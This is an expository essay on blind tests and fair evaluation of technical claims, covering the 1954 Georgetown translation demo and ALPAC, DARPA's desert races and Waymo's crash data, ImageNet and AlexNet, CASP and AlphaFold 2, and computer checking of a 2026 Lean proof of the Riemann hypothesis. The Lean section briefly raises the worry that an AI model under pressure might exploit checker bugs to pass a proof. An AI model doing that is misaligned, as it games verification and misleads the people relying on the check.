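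A fair test would have taken little work. Dostert could have frozen the codes, given the word list to a Russian speaker who had never seen the codes, and asked for a hundred new sentences. Readers who knew no Russian could then have written down what each translation meant, and someone could have compared their answers with the originals. The 701 translated a sentence every six or seven seconds, so it would have needed about eleven minutes. A harder test would have used a page from a Russian chemistry journal, with the missing words added to the dictionary but no new rules. AI researchers later made blind tests of this kind routine.

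An outsider can also test a demonstration by asking to choose the text. At a 1961 conference in Teddington, England, a company led by a former member of the Georgetown project showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* but refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins concludes that this demonstration, unlike the one in 1954, was a deception.

### What the committee found

By 1964 the government agencies paying for the research had grown impatient, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. After eight years' work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, which made the process slightly slower and more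 expensive than ordinary human translation.

In one study, people who read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Even after human editing, comprehension was 13 percent lower. ALPAC also printed samples in which a system based on Georgetown's translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", and the Air Force's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The Russian word for cell can also mean cage, and the word for tissue can also mean fabric. Garvin could avoid such choices, or settle them in advance, because he knew every sentence in which a word would appear.

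ALPAC printed these samples alongside eleven sentences from the 1954 system, which were much more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that it is unfair to compare general systems with one built for a fixed set of sentences. He is right that the comparison cannot measure ten years of progress, but it does show how much of the quality of the 1954 output came from choosing the text.

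ALPAC also found little need for the machines. About 500 translators were registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. According to Hutchins, ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made it almost shameful to be interested in machine translation. A few projects survived into the 1970s. Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963, before the committee existed. ALPAC put total spending at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks the figure for American research on translation was closer to $12 to 13 million.

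ALPAC was right about the short term. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation but did not call it impossible, and Pierce recommended up to $3 million a year for research on language with computers. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though nobody could say when. Much of the public and many scientists nevertheless took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. The inflated expectations created by the demonstration twelve years earlier contributed to this excessive pessimism.

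Yngve was right, and nothing in today's systems derives from Garvin's codes. From about 1990, researchers replaced hand-written rules with programs that learned from large collections of existing translations. In the mid-2010s, they replaced those programs with neural networks.

### 132 miles of desert

Half a century after the New York demonstration, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, arranged a much better one. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March 2004. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, but it got stuck after a little over seven miles, and nobody won the prize.

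DARPA doubled the prize money and held the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging about 19 miles per hour. Carnegie Mellon's two entries took 7 hours 5 minutes and 7 hours 14 minutes, and a team backed by a Louisiana insurance company took 7 hours 30 minutes. A military truck called TerraMax also finished, in 12 hours 51 minutes, over the ten-hour limit. All but one of the 23 went further than Sandstorm had in 2004.

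DARPA gave the teams the route, as a file of map coordinates, only two hours before the start, so they could not tune a vehicle to a particular bend as Garvin had tuned his codes to a particular sentence. DARPA also set the distance, the time limit and the rules, and the failures of 2004 had shown that a vehicle could fail such a test. Five vehicles from four teams finished, which made it unlikely that one lucky design was responsible. This happened just nineteen months after the 2004 failures, so anyone who had concluded from them that the problem was decades away was wrong.

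Stanley's software helps to explain the improvement. The car's lasers could distinguish smooth ground from rough only a short way ahead, so the program learned, while driving, how the smooth ground looked on camera and used this to find more of it further off. This let the car go faster than its lasers alone would have allowed. Because the program kept learning, it could adapt when the colour of the track changed.

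The race left out most of what makes driving difficult. The vehicles followed a marked corridor on closed desert tracks, with no pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary traffic, and officials could halt one by radio to keep it clear of another. In 2007 DARPA added moving traffic on the streets of a closed air base, and six vehicles finished. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started a project in 2009 that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win. The service reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

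### One serious crash in almost five million miles

One honest success can establish feasibility, meaning that a machine can do the task at all. Reliability is how often the machine fails across all the conditions in which people will use it. Counting successes measures reliability well when failures are common, so a hundred sentences would have been enough to test machine translation in 1954. Counting works badly for driving, because even ordinary human drivers very rarely have a serious crash.

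Waymo puts the human rate at 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, on city streets like those its cars use. That is one in about 4.8 million miles. If crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is

e^(−r × m)

For the 132 miles of the 2005 race, this gives:

- a car as safe as a human driver: 99.997 percent
- a car a hundred times as dangerous: 99.7 percent

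Either car would almost certainly finish without a serious crash, so the race could not show which was safer. That would take much more driving. The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when the crash rate times the miles driven (r × m) reaches about 3, which at the human rate takes 14.3 million miles. A car that covered that distance without a serious crash would very probably be safer than a human driver. Getting the same evidence from desert races would take more than 100,000 in a row without a serious crash. Deaths are rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so the same test for deaths would take about 250 million miles.

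Waymo's cars have now driven such distances, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 180 instead of 1,020. It puts the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 95 percent, or about 3 instead of 58. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), said that Waymo's crash rates could now be compared directly with those of human drivers.

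These are a company's figures about its own product, and the human crash rate used for comparison includes an estimate of unreported crashes. But an outside study found fairly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes overall and 81 percent fewer with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

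On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, but it also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

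The ban does not contradict the safety record, because the human crash rates that Waymo compares its cars with leave out freeways. A low average can also hide a rare situation that the software regularly gets wrong. If one person misreads a row of traffic cones, the next may still read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so one car's mistake is likely to recur in the others, as it did with three of them on Route 101. The regulator acted on such repeated mistakes without waiting for an injury. If Waymo changes the software to correct the fault, its 271 million miles will be somewhat weaker evidence of safety, because an older version drove them.

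## Image recognition in 2012 and protein structure in 2020: blind tests on a shared problem

Leon Dostert could have run a fair test in 1954 by having somebody outside the project write the Russian sentences. Many research fields now run such tests as contests, called shared tasks. The organisers set one problem, give every team the same practice material and withhold the answers to the test cases. Two of these contests changed what specialists believed. In 2012 a neural network won a contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin, and in 2020 a program predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many laboratory experiments measure them.

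### Why the answers stay hidden

Each team builds its program using training cases that come with the answers. The team then runs the program on test cases without answers and submits the output. The organisers score every entry by a rule they published beforehand.

When the answers are hidden, a team cannot fit its program to the test the way Paul Garvin fitted his codes to sentences he already had. A program that only memorised its training photographs and their labels would make no mistakes on those photographs but would have to guess on new ones. With 1,000 possible labels and five guesses per photograph, it would be right 0.5 percent of the time.

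A contest also prevents selective reporting, since the organisers publish the bad scores along with the good ones. Because every team works on the same cases, an easy set would raise everyone's score, so a team that finishes far ahead must have done something different.

Teams that can submit many times may still learn a little about the hidden answers from their scores. Suppose a team submits 1,000 versions of a program, each with a true error rate of 16 percent and mistakes unrelated to those of the other versions. On 100,000 test cases, chance would typically shift a score by about 0.12 percentage points, and the luckiest version would look about 0.4 points better than it is. That could decide a close contest but can't explain a lead of ten points.

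Even when the answers are hidden, the test cases may differ from the ones that matter elsewhere. DARPA's desert race was a fair test of driverless vehicles, but it had no pedestrians, so it couldn't show whether the vehicles could drive safely around people.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's group gathered from the web and had online workers label. From 2010 a yearly contest used 1,000 of its categories. As *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes, teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then used the programs to label 100,000 new ones that the organisers had collected for the contest. The organisers revealed the scores only at the end.

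Each photograph had one official label but might show several things, so a program could name up to five objects. If a picture of fruit on a table had the label "lemon", a program that answered table, bowl, orange, lemon and knife was right. An answer that left out the lemon was wrong, even if everything it named was in the picture. The top-5 error is the share of photographs a program gets wrong under this rule.

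In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Its top-5 error was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The usually quoted 15.3 percent relied on extra training photographs. With only the supplied photographs, AlexNet's error was 16.4 percent, a fairer comparison that still means about 9,800 fewer mistakes than the runner-up on the test set. Luck could account for a few tenths of a percentage point of the gap.

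The other entrants relied on features that people had designed, such as summaries of the directions of edges in each patch of an image. The best such program had an error of 25.8 percent in 2011, and the best in 2012 did no better. The two years are only roughly comparable because the organisers had changed 90 of the categories. The winners' errors, using only the supplied data, show how sharply the trend changed. The figures after 2014 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

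| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

### An old method with more data

Most of the ideas in AlexNet were old. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each detecting one pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a network of this kind, modelled on findings about the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Yann LeCun then trained such networks by backpropagation, a procedure from the 1980s that works backwards from each error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts every connection slightly.

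By the 2000s few researchers in computer vision took neural networks seriously. In a 2017 article for Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, one of the sceptics, recalled a joke at one leading conference that a paper with "neural networks" in its title was less likely to be accepted.

The Toronto team made the network much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers, and trained it on graphics chips developed for video games. The team also used recent improvements, including a simpler response for each unit, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Another was dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Malik gave much of the credit to the data and the computing power. The basic method was old, but earlier collections of photographs were either too small to train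 such a network or so simple that vision researchers regarded them as toys.

### The test that the sceptics wanted

By his own account, Malik told Hinton before AlexNet that the vision community would want results on the real-world datasets it used, and he likes to think this helped to inspire the work. In some retellings, he told Hinton that success at object detection in an older contest, PASCAL VOC, would convince him, but Malik himself doesn't mention naming that test. In detection, a program has to find each object and draw a box around it, which is harder than naming something in the picture.

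The question about detection came up in October 2012, at the workshop where the Toronto team presented its result. According to Malik, everyone was impressed, but people argued about how general the result was. They wondered whether it would carry over to detection, and whether other groups could reproduce it or would find it fragile. Some also worried about the training procedure, which improves a network in small steps and isn't guaranteed to end near the best solution. So the sceptics chose detection as a test before anyone had passed it, but after seeing the ImageNet scores.

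Malik then helped to run the test himself. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, a paper he co-wrote, presented a system called R-CNN. It worked in four steps:

1. An existing program picked out about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region to a standard square.
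3. A network of AlexNet's design turned each square into a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. A simple classifier for each of the 20 categories used those numbers to decide whether the region contained, say, a bicycle.

The usual score for detection, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On the 2010 PASCAL test, R-CNN scored 53.7, while the best earlier system scored 40.4. The comparison with a system from Amsterdam is more informative, because that system used the same candidate regions but hand-designed features. It scored 35.1, and R-CNN scored 50.2 even without a final step that corrected the boxes. The Berkeley team had tuned its system on older data and submitted each of its two versions to the PASCAL server only once, so it could not pick the best of several scores for either version.

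PASCAL had far too few photographs to train a large network. The team first trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it on PASCAL's photographs, which added 8 points. This showed, as no ImageNet score could, that what the network had learned from naming objects in whole photographs was useful for a different task with different pictures.

The 2013 ImageNet contest showed that AlexNet's result was not fragile. It attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and according to Russakovsky and colleagues the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks. Of the 18 teams with a classification score, 16 beat the previous year's runner-up and nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 percent. Cold fusion was never replicated on anything near this scale. The test photographs were the same as in 2012, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image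 Recognition* (2014) confirms, so the results can be compared directly. An Amsterdam team cut its error rate from 29.6 to 14.3 percent in a year.

The networks still took skill to use. Most of the systems that R-CNN competed with on ImageNet's own detection task in 2013 also contained convolutional networks. Their scores ranged from 1.0 to 24.3, with 11.5 for an entry from the University of Toronto, while R-CNN scored 31.4. Malik wrote that training these networks was an art that students and company employees could learn. He also admitted that nobody had a convincing theory of why the training worked so reliably. Vision researchers switched to the networks without such a theory, much as physicists had accepted the new superconductors without one.

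### New photographs from the same recipe

Researchers worked with the same test photographs for years, keeping the designs that scored well and dropping the others. Even if no team cheated, the field as a whole might have been fitting its programs to those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by building a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible.

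Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old photographs corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If the drop had come from researchers fitting their designs to the old test, the newest and best-scoring programs should have lost the most. The paper's explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder.

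The contest therefore ranked the methods well, but its scores were a poor guide to how often any of them would be right on other photographs. A small, accidental change in how people chose the photographs caused the drop, and deliberately altering images can reduce accuracy far more.

### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring a shape can take years. When Christian Anfinsen accepted a Nobel Prize in 1972, he argued that the order of the amino acids should in theory determine the shape completely. If so, the shape could in principle be predicted from the order, but his argument didn't show how. Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes, far too many to try one by one.

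By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress, but their methods disappointed people who tried to use them. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years.

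CASP is a double-blind test. Experimenters who have just determined a protein's structure, or soon will, share its amino acid sequence but withhold the structure. The teams have three weeks to return a prediction, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and the organisers choose proteins that are harder than average. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, knowing each team only by a number. For some CASP proteins, nobody knew the structure when the predictions came in, whereas ImageNet's organisers had the labels before the contest began.

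The first contest went badly. In 1997 the New York Times headlined its report on the second contest "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that failure could "no longer be guaranteed". Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, and some people in the field wondered whether they would ever solve the problem.

### The GDT score

CASP's main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as it can. It then checks one carbon atom in each amino acid and finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of a typical atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

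GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 70 percent of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2, 98 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (70 + 90 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 89.5.

The more obvious measure is the root-mean-square distance, but one loose end can greatly inflate it. Suppose 90 percent of a prediction is perfect and the other 10 percent, a floppy tail, is 30 ångströms out of place. The GDT is 90, but the root-mean-square distance is √(0.1 × 30²) ≈ 9.5 ångströms, which suggests that the whole shape is wrong.

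According to a rough guide from Lupas and colleagues, a prediction that scores 20 is largely random, one that scores 50 has the right overall arrangement, and scores above 80 mean that more and more of the details are right. Moult considered about 90 to be competitive with experiment, while Lupas and his colleagues put models built from experimental data above 95. Neither figure is a sharp threshold like k = 1 in a chain reaction. Measurements have errors of their own, so a small enough difference between prediction and experiment doesn't count against the prediction.

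### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its program AlphaFold ranked first but produced the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. Several leading groups adopted similar neural networks that year, and the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to over 60.

DeepMind rebuilt AlphaFold for the 2020 test. The new version, AlphaFold 2, compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two amino acids tend to change together across many species, they probably touch in the folded shape. Earlier programs had used this clue to estimate distances and then built a shape from the distances in a separate step. DeepMind trained one network to go from sequence to structure, so that errors in the final shape could be used to adjust every part of the network. It learned from about 170,000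 structures that experimenters had measured and published over several decades.

DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports a median GDT of 92.4 for all proteins and 87.0 for the hardest group. Nearly two thirds of the predictions were comparable to experimental structures, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

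The assessors were suspicious at first. In August 2020, when they knew the team only as group 427, the assessor Nick Grishin said that the team was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen proposed an extra test. His group had X-ray measurements of a protein from a microbe's membrane, but had failed for almost ten years to work out the structure from them. X-rays scattered from a crystal make a pattern of spots, and detectors record how bright the spots are but lose other information that the calculation needs. A guess at the protein's shape can supply the missing information, but only if it is accurate enough.

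Lupas's group used Group 427's prediction to solve the structure. That prediction had a GDT of around 80, while the next-best groups' predictions scored around 55 and were too inaccurate to be much help. Nobody could have leaked the structure because nobody had it, but the group could still use the X-ray data to tell whether a prediction was good.

Entries in a contest are not always independent. For this protein, 12 of the top 20 groups submitted the output of the same public program, a few with small changes.

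### What "solved" meant

DeepMind announced AlphaFold as "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". Moult made a much narrower claim at the CASP conference, that the problem was solved for single protein chains. The "protein folding problem" includes both finding a protein's final shape and explaining how the chain reaches it, and AlphaFold 2 addressed only the first.

Lupas and colleagues thought most proteins' structures could now be predicted from their sequences, provided that the program had access to its databases and the protein had a stable shape. But a sequence also determines the route by which the protein folds, how it moves as conditions change, and which other molecules it binds. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 was a first step towards predicting these things.

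They also dismissed two objections as semantics: that a solution ought to bring understanding, and that AlphaFold 2 did not really work from a single sequence, because it relied on the sequences of related proteins. The first objection is partly about words, since a biologist who needs a structure can use a correct one without knowing why the program found it. The second has turned out to matter in practice, because proteins with few known relatives are still among the hardest cases.

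A single fixed shape is also the wrong answer for some proteins. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution, where they can move. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three proteins from the 2020 contest that had NMR data. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the raw measurements as well as or better than the experimenters' own structure. For the third, which moves a great deal, it fitted worse. The first two cases illustrate that the official answers in a blind test can contain mistakes, so a very good entry may lose points for a correct prediction.

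### Where protein prediction stands

Other groups soon caught up. In the 2022 contest, most of them produced high-quality predictions for most of the proteins, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*. By the 2024 contest, groups had little left to improve on single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem "nearly solved" for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, and reports that at least one group predicted each overall fold correctly. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise found hardly any room for improvement in the path of the main chain, though groups still had trouble identifying their own best predictions.

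Much of the rest of structure prediction is still difficult. Predictions of complexes, in which several proteins fit together, improved greatly in 2022 but only moderately in 2024. The organisers' page for the latest contest, CASP (2026), describes a "performance plateau" and lists complexes of antibodies with their targets as a major area of failure. An antibody develops in one body within weeks, so there is no long evolutionary record of matching changes in the antibody and its target. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the best group on these complexes in 2024 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time without using AlphaFold as its main tool. Predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins are often less accurate than experiments. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, neural networks are usually no better than older methods, and both fail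 badly when no related structure is known.

The organisers therefore designed the 2026 contest around these weaknesses, and its results came out in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their results. A first place shows only that the team did better than its rivals, so the plateau may have continued.

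General-purpose AI agents are well behind the specialised programs. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, asked 12 of them to predict the structures of proteins from the 2024 contest by writing their own code, without using other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. On proteins with no similar structure in the databases, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2. The test was not blind in CASP's sense, because experimenters had since released structures from the 2024 contest and an agent's training data might have included some of them. However, the score of 24.1 suggests that Fable 5.2 could reproduce little of any such data without the databases.

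### A better method and a finished task

Even with five guesses per photograph, AlexNet got about one in six wrong, and better networks replaced it within a year. Researchers cared about it because its method might work on other tasks. They could not judge its importance from the ImageNet score alone, so they had to try the method elsewhere, and R-CNN was the first convincing trial. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, was valuable for its output. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins, and biologists could use them even if the method never worked on anything else.

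Because of this difference, passing a threshold means less in image recognition than in protein structure. A trained person has a top-5 error of about 5 percent on ImageNet. ResNet passed that figure in 2015, and some people called its performance superhuman, but nothing in particular became possible when the error fell from 5.1 percent to 4.9. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017 because error rates had little further to fall, although programs still made mistakes on new photographs that a person would not. A GDT near 90 means more because a prediction that good can often replace a measurement. Even a GDT of about 80 was enough for Lupas's group to finish a structure it had been stuck on for years.

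The two results also support different forecasts. After R-CNN, someone could reasonably expect convolutional networks to improve many other image tasks, but not know which would come next or by how much. After CASP14, the 2020 contest, a biologist could expect a good structure for the next ordinary protein, but had much less reason to expect one for an antibody attached to its target. Neither advance was easy to predict from earlier scores. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said that AlphaFold 2's result had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Four years earlier, the contest's record still showed more than a decade of very little progress.

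## The Riemann hypothesis in 2026: a proof checked by computer before people understood it

In November 2026 computers took about a day to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians accepted the proof as correct although nobody, including the man who announced it, could follow it from beginning to end. A proof can be checked without an outside answer because each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, whereas CASP's assessors can score a predicted protein structure only after somebody has measured the real one. People can check a proof's steps too, but few have the patience. Grigori Perelman began posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and experts spent about three years working through it.

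### A statement about zeros

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that the same quantity equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2 and so lie on one vertical line.

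The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, is too high by 38,263. Each zero adds a wave to this error, and a zero to the right of the line would add a bigger one. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the hypothesis holds, the error for numbers up to x (once x is above 2,657) is always less than

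√x × ln x / (8π)

For a trillion this is about 1.1 million, or 0.003 percent of the count.

By 2026 computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function and found them all on the critical line. Mathematicians didn't regard this as proof, because a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. For example, the logarithmic integral, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number, is too high at every large number where anyone has counted the primes, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is also too low infinitely often. The first such case probably lies near 10³¹⁶, far beyond any possible count.

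### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There had been little sign that a proof was coming. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, an article about an earlier result on prime numbers, had reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis.

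Alpöge released the proof as code for Lean, a proof assistant, and published no paper with the note. A mathematician using Lean writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed.

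*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release contains 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) says it is seven times the size of Mathlib. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

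*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an early guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps. The estimate shows that, for arbitrarily large Y, certain sums over primes do not rise much above √x anywhere between x = Y and x = Y^(3/2). A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums higher than that, so there is no such zero. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any non-trivial zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

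Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. According to Maier, Alpöge traced the approach to Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves in a different number system. He credited Claude with the decisive idea of imitating that method with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. He also admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. This was a poor start by Ngo's rule of thumb that the author of a breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight compellingly.

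### Four questions, published in advance

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposed four questions for judging a release of this kind. He was responding, in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. He disagreed both with readers who assumed that any paper with Lean code must be right and with those who thought Lean's checks meant little because AI systems would find ways round them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions on 21 November and certified the proof. Buzzard had not written the questions with Alpöge's proof in mind, so nobody could suspect him of choosing a test that it would pass.

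He first asked whether the formal statement means what it should. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Other statements are much harder to read. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

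The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year before. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value everywhere. As *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof.

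Next, the code has to compile, meaning Lean can turn the source files into complete formal proofs without errors. This is an obstacle for very large projects. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, and they all produced the same export file, a complete record of the proof that other programs can check.

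The third question is whether the code proves the statement that everyone has read, since a familiar name in a large library may not mean what readers expect. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. The proof's assumptions also matter, because anyone can prove anything by adding a suitable axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

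### Who checks the checker?

Buzzard's last question was whether the proof is valid, which depends on whether the checker is sound. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, wrote that AI agents had become very effective at finding these bugs. People worried that a model under pressure to produce a proof might exploit one instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, called this risk theoretical because he had never seen an agent try to exploit a bug unless asked to.

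Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, built a stronger checker called con-leche. A mathematical proof shows that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a fault, so he reduced that risk by writing a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Both checkers would be affected only if both languages' software had a fault.

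Andrew Sutherland of MIT had most of his results by the evening of 20 November. His table includes nanoda and lean4lean, which are kernels written independently of Lean's own.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling | all 175,187 files, no errors |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean, file by file | accepted all 175,187, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
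| nanoda, whole proof | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, whole proof | accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparing statements | all five theorems match |

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled and checked the proof separately, and reported the next day that he had found no errors either (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

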